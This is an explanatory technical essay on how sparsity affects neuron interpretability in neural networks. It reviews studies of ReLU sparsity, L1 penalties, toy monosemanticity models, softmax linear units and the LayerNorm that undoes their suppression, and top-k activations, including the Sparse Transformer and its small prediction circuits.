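Ordinary training pushes neurons only weakly towards single meanings when features are rare, as the most important ones in language models are, even though two common machine-learning methods, ReLU and a penalty on weights, correspond to constraints in this theory. Suppose that a neuron adds two features, x₁ and x₂, that are never negative and are usually zero. Its energy is the average of x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, and only the last term comes from mixing the features. If each feature is independently present 5 per cent of the time, with a strength drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, that term adds less than 4 per cent to the energy. If the two never occur together, it adds nothing. A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, like the one that Bricken and colleagues found, therefore uses about as much energy as two separate neurons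 would.

Both brains and artificial networks can also read codes that are hard for a person to interpret one unit at a time. Lennie estimates that an average neuron in the human cortex makes about 17,500 contacts with other neurons. A receiving neuron combines signals from many sources, and can easily read the pair code by responding only when both members of a pair are active. The later layers of an artificial network can do the same, and training adjusts them to whatever code the earlier layers produce. A person who inspects one unit at a time, however, is left with 20 candidate meanings. Neither the brain's energy budget nor a network's training loss penalizes a code for being hard for people to read, so engineers who want readable units have to find a constraint that does.

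## ReLU, sparsity penalties and the softmax linear unit

The mildest ways to make a network sparse are to change the function each neuron applies to its input, or to add an activity penalty to the training objective. With either method, the number of active neurons depends on training rather than being set in advance. It can be very low even when nobody has tried to reduce it.

### How ReLU produces zeros

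A ReLU neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. When z is negative, the neuron outputs exactly zero and adds nothing to the residual stream. Many language models instead use smoother functions such as GELU, which is close to z·sigmoid(1.7z), where the sigmoid rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows. When z is −1, GELU outputs about −0.15, so almost every neuron is slightly active on every token, and counting the active ones requires an arbitrary cut-off. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods that rely on exact zeros do not apply directly to most current models.

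Before training, a network's weights are random and z is negative about half the time, so about half of the ReLU neurons are active. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that this share fell during training in T5-Base, a language model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each, even though the researchers had not penalised activity. By the end of training, only 2.7 per cent of neurons were active on an average token, or about 83 per layer. The figure ranged from 1.1 per cent in the sparsest layer to 12.0 per cent in the densest.

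They found the same pattern in image models and on text the model had not seen in training. Larger models were sparser, and in a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1 per cent of their neurons active. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of active neurons, although their number rose.

Li and colleagues recorded the first layer of a trained T5 on 409,600 tokens. About 93.5 per cent of the neurons were active on less than a tenth of the tokens, a few were active on about half, and none was silent throughout. This rules out the possibility that the average is low because a few neurons are always on and the rest are dead. The code is therefore fairly sparse by both measures that neuroscientists use.

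### Sparsity without anything to represent

This sparsity also appears when the structure is removed from the training data, so it is not by itself evidence that each neuron responds to its own concept. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on images with random labels, and in another experiment on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer were active, and with random pixels the first four layers were sparser than with real photographs. In a third experiment, the network received an endless supply of new random images with random labels, so it could not memorise them. Some middle layers then had 10 to 20 per cent of their neurons active, still far below the half that were active before training.

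They suggest that the cause lies in the first steps of training, and they prove a result about those steps. Suppose that a network's output is f = Σ aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ is the vector it contributes. The target is y and the loss is ½|f − y|². For an active neuron i, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activation is

aᵢ|vᵢ|² + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y,

where the sum runs over the other neurons. At the start, the vectors are random, independent of one another and unrelated to the target, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is always positive. Raising the activation therefore increases the loss on average, and training pushes the activation down. In plainer terms, an untrained neuron contributes noise, and the quickest improvement is to contribute less of it.

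The proof covers only the start of training, because the vectors soon depend on the data. In T5, however, the share of active neurons fell early and then stayed roughly level. Whatever the full explanation, a network can become sparse while learning from pure noise, which contains no concepts for its neurons to represent. The percentage of inactive neurons is therefore poor evidence that the active ones have clear meanings.

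### Adding a penalty

Engineers can reduce activity further by adding an L1 penalty on activations to the training loss. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) applied one to language models with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. These models use gated neurons, which are common in recent models. In each neuron, the output of a ReLU multiplies a second weighted sum, so the neuron still outputs zero whenever the ReLU does.

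Without a penalty, the model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average of 911 active neurons out of 5,632 in each layer, or 16 per cent. With a mild penalty, the average fell below 30, about half a per cent, while mean accuracy on seven reasoning tasks fell only slightly, from 46.4 to 46.2 per cent. Stronger penalties lowered performance more, and the strongest left less than one active neuron per layer on average. With the mild penalty, larger models again had fewer active neurons, with 24 per layer at 2 billion parameters compared with 39 at 0.5 billion.

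The number of active neurons varied widely around these low averages. Within a layer, the token that activated the most neurons often activated more than ten times the average. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions, such as "doesn", make the next token easy to predict, and they activated the fewest neurons. Words that reveal what a passage is about, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, as did the first few tokens of any text. An overseer who expected to read 30 neurons per layer would have to read several hundred at some of the most informative points in the text.

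The size of the penalty is also not a reliable measure of sparsity. Halving a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias while doubling its output weights halves its activation, and therefore its penalty, without changing what the network computes. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits this rescaling. Cetin and colleagues used it and also counted non-zero activations directly. But their goal was to save computation, and they did not test whether the remaining active neurons had clearer meanings.

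### Clear neurons in toy networks

The best evidence that neurons that activate less often can be easier to interpret comes from small networks whose features are all known in advance. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so that about eight were present at a time. A fixed random projection compressed them into 64 dimensions, and a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons was trained to recover the original features.

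Each neuron's score was its largest response to any one feature divided by the sum of its responses to all 512, with each feature presented alone at full strength. A neuron counted as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, so performance did not determine how readable the neurons were. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of all the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two.

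The monosemantic neurons had negative biases and the polysemantic ones had slightly positive biases. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron's input weights match the direction of one feature. Other features present also affect its input slightly, because 512 directions cannot all be at right angles in 64 dimensions. With eight features present, this interference has a standard deviation of about 0.2, on a scale where the neuron's own feature at full strength gives 1. With a bias of zero, interference would activate the neuron about half the time when its feature was absent. A bias of −0.4 reduces that to about 2.5 per cent, so the neuron activates less often and responds more specifically to its own feature. Jermyn and colleagues found a threshold of roughly 0.4 in their trained networks.

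They used this to steer training. If all the biases start around −1, no neuron is active and the network cannot learn, so they let the biases move slowly back towards zero until neurons began to respond. Networks trained this way had mostly one monosemantic neuron per feature at every learning rate tested, with no loss of performance. An L1 penalty on activations did about as well at its best setting. Too weak a penalty left neurons responding to several features, and too strong a penalty reduced performance.

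Three limitations affect how far this carries over to language models. First, the networks had twice as many neurons as features. With between 256 and 512 neurons, the clearer networks performed slightly worse than the others. Second, few features could be present at once. When the average number present reached about twice the number of dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Third, on a harder task, computing the absolute difference between two sets of features, a negative starting bias did not reliably work unless it faded very slowly.

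Even the clearest networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together made a small linear correction to every output, in effect adjusting the network's confidence that each feature was present. The correction has no meaning at the level of a single neuron, so they could explain it only by analysing the whole group.

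Their score also misses false alarms caused by interference between features, because it is measured by presenting one feature at a time. By the rough calculation above, interference activates a neuron about 2.5 per cent of the time, while the neuron's own feature is present only 1.6 per cent of the time. Most of the neuron's activations would then be false alarms, though usually weak ones.

### Training class selectivity up and down

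If readable neurons suited the network as well as the reader, training it to have more of them should do no harm. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tried something close to this with image classifiers. They defined the class selectivity of a unit as

(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They added the average score to the training objective, with a coefficient that could reward selectivity or penalise it.

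Leavitt and Morcos found that penalising selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy returned to its original level. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10 images, the penalty reduced selectivity almost to zero and lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried. At the strongest setting, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25 per cent.

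The penalised networks might have moved the same selectivity into combinations of units, which the penalty did not cover. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching each network for its most selective combinations of units. The maximum selectivity fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had mostly removed the selectivity rather than moved it.

Class selectivity is a narrow kind of readability, so these results are weaker evidence against readable neurons in general than is sometimes assumed. A unit that responds equally to all six kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and never to the four kinds of vehicle could be described in one word, yet its selectivity is only 0.29. Rewarding selectivity pushes such a unit towards a single kind of animal and removes a feature that the network could use for all six. The experiment also did not make activity sparse, since most units were still active on at least 80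 per cent of images after accuracy had begun to fall. The results show that forcing units to match categories chosen by people can reduce accuracy, and that a network can classify well with hardly any units that match them.

The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats it as an open question whether monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single concept, help or hinder a network. It cites one study in which performance improved when researchers reduced monosemanticity and another in which more monosemantic models were more capable.

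### Readability of ReLU language models

Direct measurements on ReLU language models are scarce, and those that exist are discouraging. Korznikov and colleagues trained several ordinary ReLU models on short children's stories, as a baseline for a sparser design. They used an automated interpretation score, which measures how well a language model's descriptions of neurons predict the neurons' activity. The score was 0.565 with 256 neurons per layer, 0.605 with 1,024 and 0.667 with 8,192, where guessing gives 0.5. The descriptions therefore did only a little better than chance, even though the neurons could produce exact zeros.

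The rise from the narrowest model to the widest is probably real, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.51 to 0.61 and 0.61 to 0.72, barely touch. Wider layers leave more room for separate features, as in the toy networks. They also tend to have a smaller share of neurons active, so the rise could come from width, sparsity or both. All the models had only five layers and were trained on very simple text.

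ReLU may still help compared with a smoother function. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) reports an experiment with models trained on chess games, where researchers can check what neurons represent against the true state of the board. Replacing GELU with ReLU raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829. This score reflects how much of the board one can recover from neurons that reliably indicate some property of it. Coverage, which reflects how well the best single neuron tracks each property, barely changed (0.424 with GELU, 0.418 with ReLU). The models divided their neurons into experts, so the result may not hold for an ordinary MLP layer.

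Some kinds of analysis do not need exact zeros. Arora and colleagues used neurons in ordinary language models to trace how a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled separate steps, such as going from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. The neurons were useful as groups, and the result does not require each one to have a single meaning.

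No study described here has measured readability in a language model trained with an L1 penalty as effective as that of Cetin and colleagues. The toy networks suggest that such a penalty should help if there are enough neurons, but the random-data experiments are a reason not to assume that it will.

### The softmax linear unit

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic designed an activation function specifically to make neurons readable. They began with GELU, in which each neuron's input z is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on z. They replaced that number with one that depends on the whole layer:

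SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ).

The softmax turns the layer's inputs into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Each neuron's output is its input times its share. A neuron with a large input reduces the other neurons' shares and so suppresses their outputs, much as some neurons in the brain inhibit their neighbours.

In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, because e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1. The output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), roughly 5 per cent shorter than the input. The input vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but each neuron's share is a quarter, so the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the vector loses three quarters of its length. A feature that lies along one neuron therefore passes through almost unchanged, while a feature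 spread over many neurons shrinks. This should discourage superposition during training.

Unlike ReLU, SoLU shrinks weak activations but rarely sets them to exactly zero, and this caused nearly all of its problems.

Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable but greatly reduced performance. The models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. The researchers then added an extra LayerNorm immediately after the SoLU, which restored performance. Models with both, ranging from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training was less than 1 per cent slower. Results differed significantly on a couple of tests, where SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and ordinary models at trivia questions, but they were similar on most tests and showed no overall trend.

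### The blinded study

To test whether the neurons were clearer, Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models (with the extra LayerNorm) with ordinary models at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64. They drew 60 neurons at random from each model. One of the researchers, who did not know which model a neuron came from, spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages containing the neuron's strongest activations. The researcher marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of those activations.

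In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. With 240 neurons of each kind, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the share was 33 per cent in the ordinary model and 42 per cent with SoLU (roughly 20 and 25 neurons). Two identical models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time, so the study does not establish any benefit in the largest model.

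Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent subtler concepts, which an evaluator cannot recognise in two minutes. If that were the whole explanation, the ordinary 64-layer model should also have scored lower than the smaller ordinary models, but its score was barely lower. Alternatively, SoLU itself may work less well in very deep networks. Either way, the benefit faded at the largest size tested, where an overseer would need it most.

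To separate the effects of the two changes to the architecture, the researchers also trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but an ordinary activation function. Its neurons scored about halfway between those of the ordinary model and those of the SoLU model, so some of the improvement may have come from the LayerNorm. But with only 60 neurons in the control, the result is statistically compatible with the LayerNorm contributing anything from none to nearly all of the improvement.

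The gain is clearer in the more open-ended part of the work. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress with the first MLP layer of ordinary models, but with SoLU they could easily explain many of its neurons. In a one-layer SoLU model, they found a neuron that is active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. In a one-layer model, researchers can read each neuron's effect on the next-token prediction directly from the weights. This neuron made random-looking strings more likely and common English words less likely, as expected of a base64 neuron. Larger models contained separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one that responded to numbers only when they counted people.

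### How the LayerNorm undoes the suppression

The LayerNorm that restored performance also undermined the reason for using SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's average from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant does not change the output.

Within one layer, every SoLU output has the same denominator, S = Σⱼ e^(xⱼ). Dividing all of them by S is just such a multiplication, and LayerNorm cancels it:

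LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · eˣ / S) = LN(x · eˣ).

The rest of the network behaves exactly as if the softmax denominator were not there, but that denominator made the output small for a feature spread across many neurons.

LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression of a feature that is spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and a feature is spread over four of them, with inputs (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). After SoLU, the four active neurons have values of only 0.18, which someone inspecting the layer might dismiss as noise. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.09, so LayerNorm turns the vector into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), which returns the active neurons to their original value. If the feature is instead on a single neuron, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), that neuron has a value of 3.5 after SoLU and 2.6 after LayerNorm. The active value in the single-neuron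 case is therefore about 19 times larger when inspected after SoLU, but less than 3 times larger when it reaches the next part of the network.

LayerNorm does not undo all the suppression. If both features were present in one layer, the strong neuron would have a value of 4e⁴, about 218, before LayerNorm, and each weak one would have a value of e, about 2.7. LayerNorm would divide them all by the same number, leaving the ratio at about 80 to 1. A spread-out feature can therefore affect the output mainly when no strong single-neuron feature is present. Elhage and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement with two tiers, in which features that line up with neurons dominate whenever they appear, and features spread over many neurons matter when the first kind is absent.

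Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of the second tier by comparing what activates a neuron before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, examples unrelated to "left" or "right" were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as one would expect if the LayerNorm were enlarging traces of other features. The check was informal. It covered only one neuron in detail, and the researcher knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this, but they believe the difference is real because it was so large, and they had the same impression from browsing other neurons.

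The researchers also regard the recovery of performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance returned just when the network could again use overlapping features. But SoLU alone may perform badly partly because its outputs are so small that training becomes difficult. In a layer of 4,096 neurons where one has an input of 4 and the rest have 0, the strong neuron's share of the softmax is only 1.3 per cent and its output is about 0.05. It would need an input of about 8.3 to keep even half its value. The researchers originally added the LayerNorm to correct this problem of scale. The penalty of 30 to 50 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on the performance lost by suppressing superposition in these models.

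### Whether SoLU was still a gain

The flaw also affects the blinded study. The evaluators saw only the strongest activations, taken before the LayerNorm. SoLU is designed to give a neuron's strong activations a single meaning, and it pushes other meanings into the weak ones, so the test measured the neurons where they were most likely to look good. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying that they now consider this measure a poor guide for choosing architectures. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, particularly for models designed to have clean strong activations. Korznikov and colleagues likewise argue that SoLU can hide a neuron's other meanings in its lower activations without removing them.

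Elhage and colleagues nevertheless considered SoLU an improvement. They could understand many more features than before, including in layers where they had previously been stuck. They also thought the broader lesson mattered more than the particular function, because two networks can perform equally well and yet differ greatly in how easily people can read them. The toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues support that lesson with a stricter test. (Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.)

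This is a reasonable case for using SoLU to explore a model, but a much weaker one for relying on it in an audit, which depends on coverage. The researchers say that the features that do not line up with neurons are probably essential to performance and may be harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and believe that the list was complete. Reading the activations after the LayerNorm would reveal them, but the neurons look more mixed there. The hidden features survive because SoLU makes weak activations small but not zero, so the LayerNorm can scale them back up. A design would have to set weak activations to exactly zero to prevent this.

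## Keeping only the k strongest neurons

Top-k activation sets all but the strongest neurons in a layer to exactly zero. An MLP layer that uses it computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where V_in and V_out are the layer's input and output weights, and TopK keeps the k largest activations. If six neurons have the values (3, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0) after the ReLU and k = 2, the result is (3, 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0). With SoLU, the third and fourth neurons would keep a trace of activity that a LayerNorm could enlarge. Here they are at zero, and multiplying zero by any number leaves it at zero.

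The layer then adds to the residual stream a sum of at most k vectors, one column of V_out for each active neuron. Someone who knows which neurons are active, and how strongly, knows everything the layer contributes for that token. The rule does not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, since a pair code would satisfy it too. It also makes each neuron's output depend on how strong the other neurons are. The second neuron in the example is active at 0.9, but it would be silent if the third rose from 0.4 to 1. A description such as "active on words about fire" therefore holds only if fewer than k other neurons are stronger.

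### Why neurons die

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would affect the loss. Let uᵢ be neuron i's row of V_in, vᵢ its column of V_out, aᵢ its activation, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the neuron is among the k selected, the gradient for uᵢ is (g·vᵢ)x and the gradient for vᵢ is aᵢg. Otherwise both gradients are zero, because a small change to the neuron's weights would not change the output. Each token therefore trains at most k neurons per layer, and a neuron that is never selected, which researchers call dead, is never trained.

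*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), an early use of the rule, describes a problem with small values of k. A few units each take over a group of examples in the first passes through the data. Those units keep being selected and improving, while the rest stay as they were. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started with a large k and lowered it. On images of handwritten digits, they lowered k from 100 to 15 over the first half of training, which gave every unit a chance to learn something first.

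Some units are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) gives the example of an input vector with one entry that is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. That entry always adds 10 to the input of a unit that gives it a weight of +0.01, and subtracts 10 if the weight is −0.01. The ReLU then always sets the second unit's output to zero. A unit with a smaller positive weight gets a positive output, but it is never among the k strongest because the units with larger weights always exceed it. With identical settings, almost no SAE units died on the language model GPT-2, while 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting the average activation beforehand removed most of the problem. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead units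 for every language model they tried, so this cause probably matters less for text.

SAE researchers have also found ways to revive dead units. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a unit as dead if it has not activated for about 10 million tokens, then trains the dead units to predict what the live ones fail to reconstruct. A top-k layer inside a language model doesn't reconstruct anything, so this method has no obvious target there. A simpler option is to give dead neurons new random weights and let them compete again. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), Mack, Tou and colleagues lost up to 90 per cent of their units in early trials. They instead standardised the scores on which units compete.

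### Sparse signals between layers

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) applied a stricter version of the top-k rule to the outputs of whole layers, before anyone had applied the rule to a language model's neurons to make them readable. They added a codebook after each attention head or MLP layer in trained transformers and continued the training. A codebook is a learned list of vectors, called codes, and usually has 10,000 of them. It replaces a layer's output with the sum of the k codes closest to that output in direction. Each code is either on or off, so there are no weak activations.

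Representing a layer's activity with a few codes from a fixed set removes more information than top-k activation does. Choosing 8 codes out of 10,000 can convey at most 91 bits, compared with 16,384 bits for a vector of 1,024 ordinary 16-bit numbers. Choosing 8 neurons out of 8,192 conveys about 89 bits, but their strengths, at 16 bits each, can carry up to 128 more. Someone who looks only at which neurons are active in a top-k layer may therefore miss more than half of the information it can transmit.

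Tamkin and colleagues first used number sequences generated by a machine with 100 states, so that they knew what a model had to keep track of. In a small model with one active code per codebook, many codes corresponded to a single state. When one of these codes was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1 per cent of the time on average. For the best single neuron, set to catch the same share of cases, the figure was 70.5 per cent. Swapping the codes in the MLP layers for those of another state shifted the model's predictions almost entirely to that state. However, only 64 per cent of the transitions this model generated were valid, against 97 per cent without codebooks, and it took 128 active codes to bring the figure back to 96 per cent.

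Codes in later layers more often responded to several states, even though most of the 10,000 codes in each codebook were dead (the four MLP codebooks used 11, 1,027, 943 and 247). A shortage of codes therefore can't fully explain why states shared them. States that shared a code tended to have similar next-token predictions, so each of these codes may have had a single meaning, defined by what should come next rather than by what came before.

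The largest model tested on ordinary text had 410 million parameters and was trained further on Wikipedia articles. Its loss was 2.41 without codebooks. With eight active codes per attention head, the loss was 2.74, about the same as that of a model with 160 million parameters. Codebooks on the MLP layers were harder to train, and the loss with 100 active codes was 3.03. Splitting each layer's output into 16 parts with 64 active codes each reduced the loss to 2.57, but this makes 1,024 codes active per layer, which is hard to call sparse.

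The best evidence that these codes matter to the model comes from steering. When the researchers forced the football codes to activate, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5 to 95 per cent. The same method raised mentions of video games from 2.5 to 75 per cent. Codes also detected simple patterns, such as years beginning with 2, with over 30 per cent higher precision than the best neurons. But the researchers tested only codes they had chosen because they looked simple, so this comparison is weak evidence about the typical code.

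*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba et al., 2025) applies the top-k rule to the hidden states passed between layers rather than to the MLP neurons. Keeping only the largest entries gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which it normally lacks, because a rotation would change which entries survive. The researchers trained models with up to 24 layers and about a billion parameters on educational web pages, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 entries. They phased in the rule over the first fifth of training and left the last two layers dense.

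The table compares three of their 24-layer models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Dense, 1,024 entries | Top-k, 2,048 entries | Dense, 2,048 entries | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text | 11.76 | 11.63 | 9.33 | – |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 31.6 | 35.1 | 38.8 | about 0 |
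| ARC-Easy (school science) | 56.3 | 32.6 | 64.1 | about 25 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 32.1 | 27.9 | 37.5 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 48.9 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 50 |

Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences at the larger size as "just a few points", which is wrong for ARC-Easy, where accuracy halved, to not far above chance. Doubling the width offset the rule's effect on perplexity but not on science questions, where the narrower dense model scored 24 points higher. The benchmark scores may also be unreliable. In tests of different values of k, the rows for k = 8 and k = 64 are identical to the last digit on all six benchmarks, and the row for k = 128 repeats the dense model's scores, which looks like a copying error.

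In an eight-layer model, perplexity was 14.67 without the rule, 15.81 with half of the 1,024 entries kept and 16.13 with 64 kept. Surprisingly, most of the loss in performance came from imposing the rule at all, and tightening it by a factor of eight added little.

To measure readability, the researchers calculated the entropy of each unit's activity, which reflects how widely that activity is spread over the vocabulary. Units in the top-k layers were much more selective. Their average entropy was 6 to 7, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 400 to 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens, while in the early dense layers it was about 9.4, or some 12,000 tokens. But selective units aren't necessarily readable, since a unit that responds only to ten unrelated words would also have low entropy. A second measure uses the similarity in meaning between the tokens that activate a unit most. The top-k models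 also scored better on this measure, but it reflects how much the similarities vary, not how high they are, so a set of equally unrelated words can score well too.

The steering results are only examples. Raising a unit labelled "work" produced a passage about engines and a power plant in barely grammatical English, and raising one labelled "number" produced almost nothing but number words. Conveniently, the same unit can be followed through the whole model. For the first 1,000 training steps, the "work" unit responded to that word only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly every layer.

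### The Sparse Transformer

The most direct test of top-k activation in MLP neurons is the Sparse Transformer. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 language models on short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each model had five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They varied the number of neurons per layer from 256 to 16,384 (a width multiplier M of 1 to 64) and set the number allowed to be active, k, to 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million.

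A simple law fits the final loss of all 35 models fairly well, accounting for 94 per cent of the variation:

L = c · M^α · K^β, with c = 1.696, α = −0.038 and β = −0.015,

where K is the number of active neurons. Both exponents are negative, so wider layers and more active neurons each lower the loss. If K falls by some factor, the width has to grow by that factor raised to the power β/α, or about 0.4, to keep the loss the same. Going from k = 64 to k = 8 is a factor of eight, and 8^0.4 is about 2.3. The confidence intervals for the two exponents would allow anything from about 1.9 to 3.0.

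The 2.3 compares one sparse model with another, so it doesn't show how many more neurons a sparse layer needs than a dense one. The model that the researchers studied in detail has 8,192 neurons per layer and k = 8, while the dense model with the same loss has only 1,024, so replacing a dense layer took eight times as many neurons. The law is also too imprecise to predict small differences in loss. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, but the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the increase the law attributes to cutting k from 64 to 8.

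Dead neurons limit how far extra width can help. They made up 3.5 per cent of the main model and 22.9 per cent of the widest model with k = 8, despite the regular resets. This is why the researchers did not choose the widest model.

The main sparse model's neurons had an automated interpretation score of 0.866, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91. The dense baselines scored 0.605 at equal loss and 0.667 at equal width. Korznikov and colleagues call the difference at equal loss a 43 per cent improvement. Measured from the guessing level of 0.5, the sparse model's margin is three and a half times that of the equal-loss baseline. The comparison at equal width is more informative because it shows that most of the gain comes from capping activity, not from having more neurons.

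Applying the cap to a finished model does not seem to be enough to give each neuron a single meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 50 or so strongest neurons in layers of ordinary models such as Gemma 3 4B. With a trained linear correction to the layers' outputs, the models' predictions stayed closer to the originals than they did with transcoders. But the same neurons had mixed meanings across their wider range of activity. The cap probably has to be in place during training to change what neurons respond to.

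### Circuits of a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. They found a set of 11 neurons that preserves at least 95 per cent of this probability when every other MLP neuron is set to zero. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others to a character's hunger or to names, and those in later layers promote verbs and finally "eat". Setting the hunger neuron's activation to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

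They repeated the search for 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, and the median was 12. These numbers are small even for this model, since eight neurons are active in each of five layers for each token, and a ten-token prompt can therefore involve up to 400 separate activations.

A set of neurons can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary for it. Removing the 11 neurons in the first circuit cut the probability of "eat" to a fifth of its value, while removing 11 random ones had almost no effect. But for a prompt about a girl who brushed her hair and looked in the "mirror", three neurons were sufficient to predict "mirror", and removing them left 90 per cent of its probability. Even removing a 20-neuron circuit left 62 per cent. The model evidently had other ways to predict the word. An engineer who deleted the three-neuron circuit to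 stop the model predicting "mirror" would have failed, even though the circuit seemed to explain the prediction very well.

The circuits are also easier to find than most that an overseer would want, because the researchers chose prompts for which the model gave the answer a probability of at least 80 per cent. They left the attention layers running, so the circuits do not explain how information moved between words. They report no circuits for the dense models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the compactness is due to top-k activation. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons even in an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters.

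### Compressing the layer and trying to recover it

Because the Sparse Transformer's neurons are known and mostly readable, Korznikov and colleagues could use them to study how mixed neurons form. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the third of the five MLP layers, which has 8,192. The dense layer reproduced the sparse layer's output with an error of about 8 per cent. For each sparse neuron, they measured how the dense layer's activity was distributed when that neuron was active. They also measured how the sparse layer's activity was distributed when each dense neuron was active.

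Each sparse neuron had 80 per cent of its effect on about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. The second figure is close to the average of 160 (20 × 8,192/1,024) that simple counting predicts, as was also the case for the pair code. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time after "upon". These meanings were unrelated, as the superposition hypothesis would predict. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60 (1 means identical direction), compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairing.

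This convincingly shows that compression can produce mixed neurons in a model of real, if simple, language. It does not prove that ordinary models are compressed in this way, because the dense layer was trained to copy a sparse one, which largely forced it to compress.

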